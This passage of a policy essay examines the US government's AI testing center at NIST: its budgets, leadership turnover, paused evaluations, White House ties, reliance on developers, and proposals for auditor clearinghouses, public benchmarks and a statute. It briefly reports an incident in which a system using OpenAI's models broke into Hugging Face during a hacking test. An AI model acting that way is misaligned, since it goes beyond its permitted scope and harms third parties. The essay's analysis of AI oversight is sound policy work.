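The center also needs computers secure enough to hold private test items, and people who can run attacks on a model and understand the results. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows roughly how these costs compare. It asks for an extra $16.1 million for the center, divided like this:

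| Purpose | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 5.1 |
| Research and development contracts | 3.0 |
| Other services | 2.7 |
| Equipment and its upkeep | 2.2 |
| Communications and utilities | 1.9 |
| Grants | 0.8 |
| Supplies, travel and printing | 0.4 |

Less than a third of the requested money would go to NIST's own staff. The request covers 34 new posts, including five AI evaluation scientists, two specialists in offensive hacking and one "AI standards architect". Most would pay $143,913 or $169,279 a year, and leading AI companies can offer far more. In March 2026 NIST asked its advisory committee how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster.

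With the extra money, NIST aims to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029. Without it, the targets are four in 2027 and five a year from 2029. Even eight reports a year would barely cover Anthropic's releases alone.

### What Congress provided

The federal fiscal year starts in October. These figures come from NIST's submission and from Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST officials. Dollar amounts are in millions:

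| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 853.9 |
| Laboratory programs | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 |
| AI program | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| AI positions | 81 | 93 | 127 |
| AI staff, as full-time equivalents | 67 | 82 | 111 |

NIST's total budget rose by 60% in 2026, but its laboratories got slightly less than the year before. Members of Congress directed $663 million of the total to particular projects, many of them outside NIST. In 2024, such projects also contributed to a cut of almost $100 million in core programs, according to Tech Policy Press' *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation*.

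The projects also explain why estimates of the same proposed cut differ so much. For 2026, NIST (2025) requested $831.9 million and called this a decrease of about $628 million. That implies a baseline of about $1.46 billion, NIST's 2024 budget including the directed projects. MeriTalk measured the cut from the 2025 budget, which had no such projects, and got $325 million. A House panel rejected the cut and proposed $1.28 billion, and Congress eventually provided much more.

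The administration wants to cut NIST's total budget for 2027 by more than half while raising its AI spending by 30%. The House committee's version, from May 2026, would restore $175 million for a program that helps small manufacturers but give the laboratories $725 million, $4 million less than the administration requested (Hill Heat, *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science*, 2026). As of mid-June, the House and Senate still had to agree on a final bill.

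Cuts elsewhere in NIST could also weaken its AI testing. The request would cut funding for quantum research by 32% and biotechnology by 35%, relative to the cost of continuing current work. NIST's new blind test for general AI models uses quantum-dot diagrams and genome data, and NIST needs specialists in those fields to supply and check new items.

The center gets only a small part of NIST's AI money. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), signed by Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations, puts the center's 2026 allocation at $10 million. NIST uses a base of $11 million, which the request would raise to $27 million. Gates and Szakal give $28 million, probably because they include an inflation adjustment meant for the whole AI program. Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the center's current budget, according to *Staff at the US center for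 AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

A larger appropriation won't produce more tests if NIST can't hire people or get its spending approved in time. In 2025 NIST committed $38.2 million of the $51 million it received for AI, and its 81 AI positions provided the equivalent of 67 full-time employees. It planned to use the leftover money in 2026, but the June presentation listed its 2026 spending plan as under review by the executive branch, with three and a half months of the fiscal year left.

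### A center without a permanent head

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after about three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that a Commerce official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head in the meantime. The Senate had confirmed Raman as NIST director only on May 18, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

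On November 8, when the Associated Press published its story, Raman was still doing both jobs. The center had also stopped publishing evaluations of AI systems, and Congress had been asking why since August. The last one, the joint assessment of Kimi K3, came out three days after the news of Fall's resignation.

The halt did not stop all of NIST's testing or the center's work on guidelines. The Information Technology Laboratory launched its blind test for general AI models on July 27 (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), and the draft on measuring uplift came out on November 24. But guidelines can't replace test results, because a buyer who wants to know whether a new model resists hijacking may not have the staff to run the tests a guideline describes.

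Before the halt, the center had published at least four model evaluations in fiscal 2026, enough to meet its target for a year without extra funding. All four were about Chinese models. Reports on "frontier AI models" from any country count toward the target, so the center could meet it every year without publishing any on American models.

### Closer to the White House

On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said Secretary Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center. The Associated Press described a less formal arrangement,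 in which the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they agree that the center's officials were to report to the White House.

A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. When the Associated Press asked about the center, the White House didn't answer its specific questions but pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force, whose formation CBS News reported in October (*Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026), and to a study of AI risks he had requested from his science advisers. Neither the official nor the White House's reply to the AP explained why the reports stopped.

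The official's argument is partly persuasive. The center relies on other agencies for expertise in weapons and cyberattack, and a White House office can get those agencies to respond faster than a $10 million unit inside a measurement institute can. If the center finds a dangerous ability in a model due for release next week, someone with authority needs to know quickly. Supporters of the move also hope it will bring the center more prominence and money.

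Critics worry that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry, though no public evidence shows that this has happened. Even without altering any results, an administration can mislead people by choosing which ones to release. Suppose the center tests ten American models and three do badly. If it publishes accurate reports on only the other seven, readers will think that American models always pass.

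The budget request gives some reason for concern about the center's independence. It says the extra money will accelerate "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and it sets aside $5 million for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". An evaluator with these aims can still measure honestly, but a bad result for an American model could make next year's budget harder to justify. The request also adopts a government-wide policy against paying to publish research unless a statute requires it or an agency approves it in advance. That policy is mainly about journal fees, and NIST can post reports on its own website, but requiring advance approval is a poor practice for an organization that others need to trust.

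The center could reduce these worries without moving any staff. It already chooses some benchmarks before it sees the results. It could also announce each evaluation at the start and publish at least a summary within a fixed time, so that outsiders would notice a missing report. The summary could leave out details that would help an attacker.

### Depending on the companies it tests

The center also depends on AI developers. Its agreements are voluntary, so a company that dislikes how the center handles a result can withhold its next model. Some of the center's private benchmarks and data come from outside organizations, and those that sell tests or services to AI companies have an incentive to please them. Even without lying, an evaluator that needs access again in three months may describe a borderline result more favorably.

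Still, without close cooperation with developers, the center could test American models only after release and with their safeguards on. It would miss problems developers could have fixed before release, and it couldn't tell how much of a good result came from the filters around a model.

Jake Taylor, who helped set up NIST's AI safety work in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, says in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the government's first team should have worked inside and alongside the leading laboratories but had neither the money nor the access. He compares AI testing with chip manufacturing, where testing only finished wafers shows that one has failed, but measuring after each step shows which step went wrong in time to correct it.

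His most telling example is from summer 2026, when a system using OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in, but OpenAI took another five days to trace it to its own test. An embedded government team might have made the connection sooner, but that is hard to know because OpenAI's own staff had the same records.

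Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for independent evaluators inside the laboratories, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The idea is more practical with support from a company that would be evaluated, but evaluators who share an office with developers for a year might not stay independent. Rotating them between companies would help, but the center would need many more staff. Three people at each of six companies would take up 18 of the 34 posts that NIST has requested.

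A center with the president's support could probably insist on better access from developers, since few companies would want to refuse him. But if the president wants American companies to look good, the center's ties to both the White House and developers would give it reason to play down a bad result.

### Auditors with little to audit against

Demand for measurement is growing faster than the center. According to Taylor, the June 2026 executive order on AI calls for a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The center also has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI that make evaluation more important. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI directs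 developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

The most urgent demand comes from the voluntary safety pact that AI companies made with President Trump in September. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors.

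An auditor can do some useful work without standards for testing. Suppose a company has promised to test every model for help with biological weapons before release. The auditor can compare the dates of the tests with the dates of the releases and check whether anyone removed bad results from the report. But a company that ran 20 easy questions once would have kept its promise, and the auditor would need a standard for what counts as an adequate test in order to object.

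NIST has parts of such a criterion. An auditor could use the draft AI 800-2 to check whether the company defined what it was measuring, kept its logs and reported its margins of error. But AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmarks and sets no minimum for how good a result has to be. The planned TEVV standard is probably years away. For now, each auditor will have to choose its own criteria or accept the company's, and six audits done this way may be impossible to compare.

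Qualified auditors are also scarce. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, an older report from another part of the Commerce Department, found that demand for experts in responsible AI far exceeded the supply of people ready to do the work. It recommended training more students in fields such as applied statistics. That is sensible, but those students won't become experienced auditors by the end of December, so the companies will probably hire firms they already know.

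### A clearinghouse for auditors

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh want to stop AI companies from choosing their own auditors. Their paper, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), calls for a federal clearinghouse that would oversee auditing firms, accredit those that meet minimum standards, and assign an auditor to each job. Companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the system. They point out that nobody relies on carmakers' own assessments of crash safety, whereas claims about AI safety still come from the developer or a vendor the developer chose.

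Assigning auditors to companies prevents a company from choosing the auditor most favorable to it. Suppose a company's controls are inadequate, and each of three auditors has a 20% chance of missing this, independently of the others. An assigned auditor will wrongly pass the company 20% of the time. If the company can instead get a preliminary opinion from all three and hire the most favorable, the chance of a wrong pass rises to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, and the public can be misled even though all three auditors are honest.

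Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under federal oversight partly because they expect federal agencies to become less independent. They cite the Supreme Court decisions in *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' deference to agencies on unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerns the president's power to remove the heads of independent agencies. But the clearinghouse would also be federal, so an administration could pressure it through accreditation or the choice of auditors. Choosing auditors at random from qualified firms would limit the second risk.

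The fees are another weak point. If six companies each paid $5 million a year, the clearinghouse would have $30 million, more than the center would get under the 2027 request. A company that disliked its audit could leave and take a sixth of the money with it, and the companies with the most to hide might never join. A compulsory fee would solve both problems, but Congress would have to pass a law, which the companies would probably resist.

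Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a gentler version, a pooled fund under independent management, which would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors sharing costs. Assessors would need a record of finding faults in AI systems and good security of their own. According to the plan, money isn't enough without professional rules and checks, such as having a second person review each decision. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent checks, reports in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that Anthropic's policy framework says "self-assessment is not enough" and supports licensing and pooled funding.

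### Public tests

Taylor proposes that the center publish standardized tests alongside its classified ones, starting with biological defense, child safety and ways to trace AI-generated material. NIST's consortium already had groups working on these subjects. Federal agencies could then ask sellers for evidence from the tests, including the methods and margins of uncertainty. NIST has run a similar program for encryption products since 1995, and federal demand helped create a market for products that passed.

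Taylor contrasts this with a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that the leading laboratories would fund. It would test models that companies volunteered up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". The objection also partly applies to his own embedded teams, although public money would pay for them.

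One argument against public tests is that they show attackers what to evade. Taylor replies that the encryption methods protecting federal systems are public, and that people trust them because NIST developed the standards in the open. The comparison only partly holds, because a good encryption method stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret, while a benchmark loses much of its value once developers can train on its questions. Some questions about biological weapons are also dangerous to publish.

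The center could improve its arrangement by following NIST's face recognition tests, which have public rules and hidden photos. It could also release a few harmless sample items so that outsiders could judge whether the questions made sense. It would still need money for new hidden items as old ones leaked.

Taylor also wants tests to include formal checks, in which a computer verifies every step of an argument. These work very well for mathematics, where anyone can download a proof and check it in minutes. They will help less with child safety, because no formula defines a harmful conversation.

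### A law for the center

The center began under a 2023 executive order, and the Commerce Department has since changed its name and duties without a new law. Two bills in 2024, the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House, would have given a NIST center for AI testing a statutory basis. Committees approved both, but neither became law. In 2026 Fathom welcomed a congressional discussion draft on independent verification. The draft's sponsors released it early so that others could suggest changes.

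A statute would make it harder for a president or commerce secretary to close the center or move its work elsewhere. It could also require the center to test models, replace worn-out benchmarks and publish results by a deadline, which the existing law on NIST and AI does not do. The publishing requirement would probably matter most, because Congress could then treat a missing report as a breach of the law instead of a change in practice.

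A statute would not itself provide money, which Congress decides separately each year. It also would not guarantee a permanent director or protect one from being fired. A detailed law could go out of date. If Congress had listed the required tests in 2023, it would probably have included tests of chatbots and left out agents. A better law would name the duty, such as measuring whether frontier models can help attackers, and let the center choose the tests.

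Some developers may fear that a permanent testing center will turn into a licensing agency. Congress could deny the center licensing power in the statute and still require it to publish its results. It would be harder to write a law that keeps the center useful to the White House in an emergency but lets it publish results the White House dislikes. The clearest safeguard would be a publication deadline that only a written national security finding could extend, with a copy sent to Congress.
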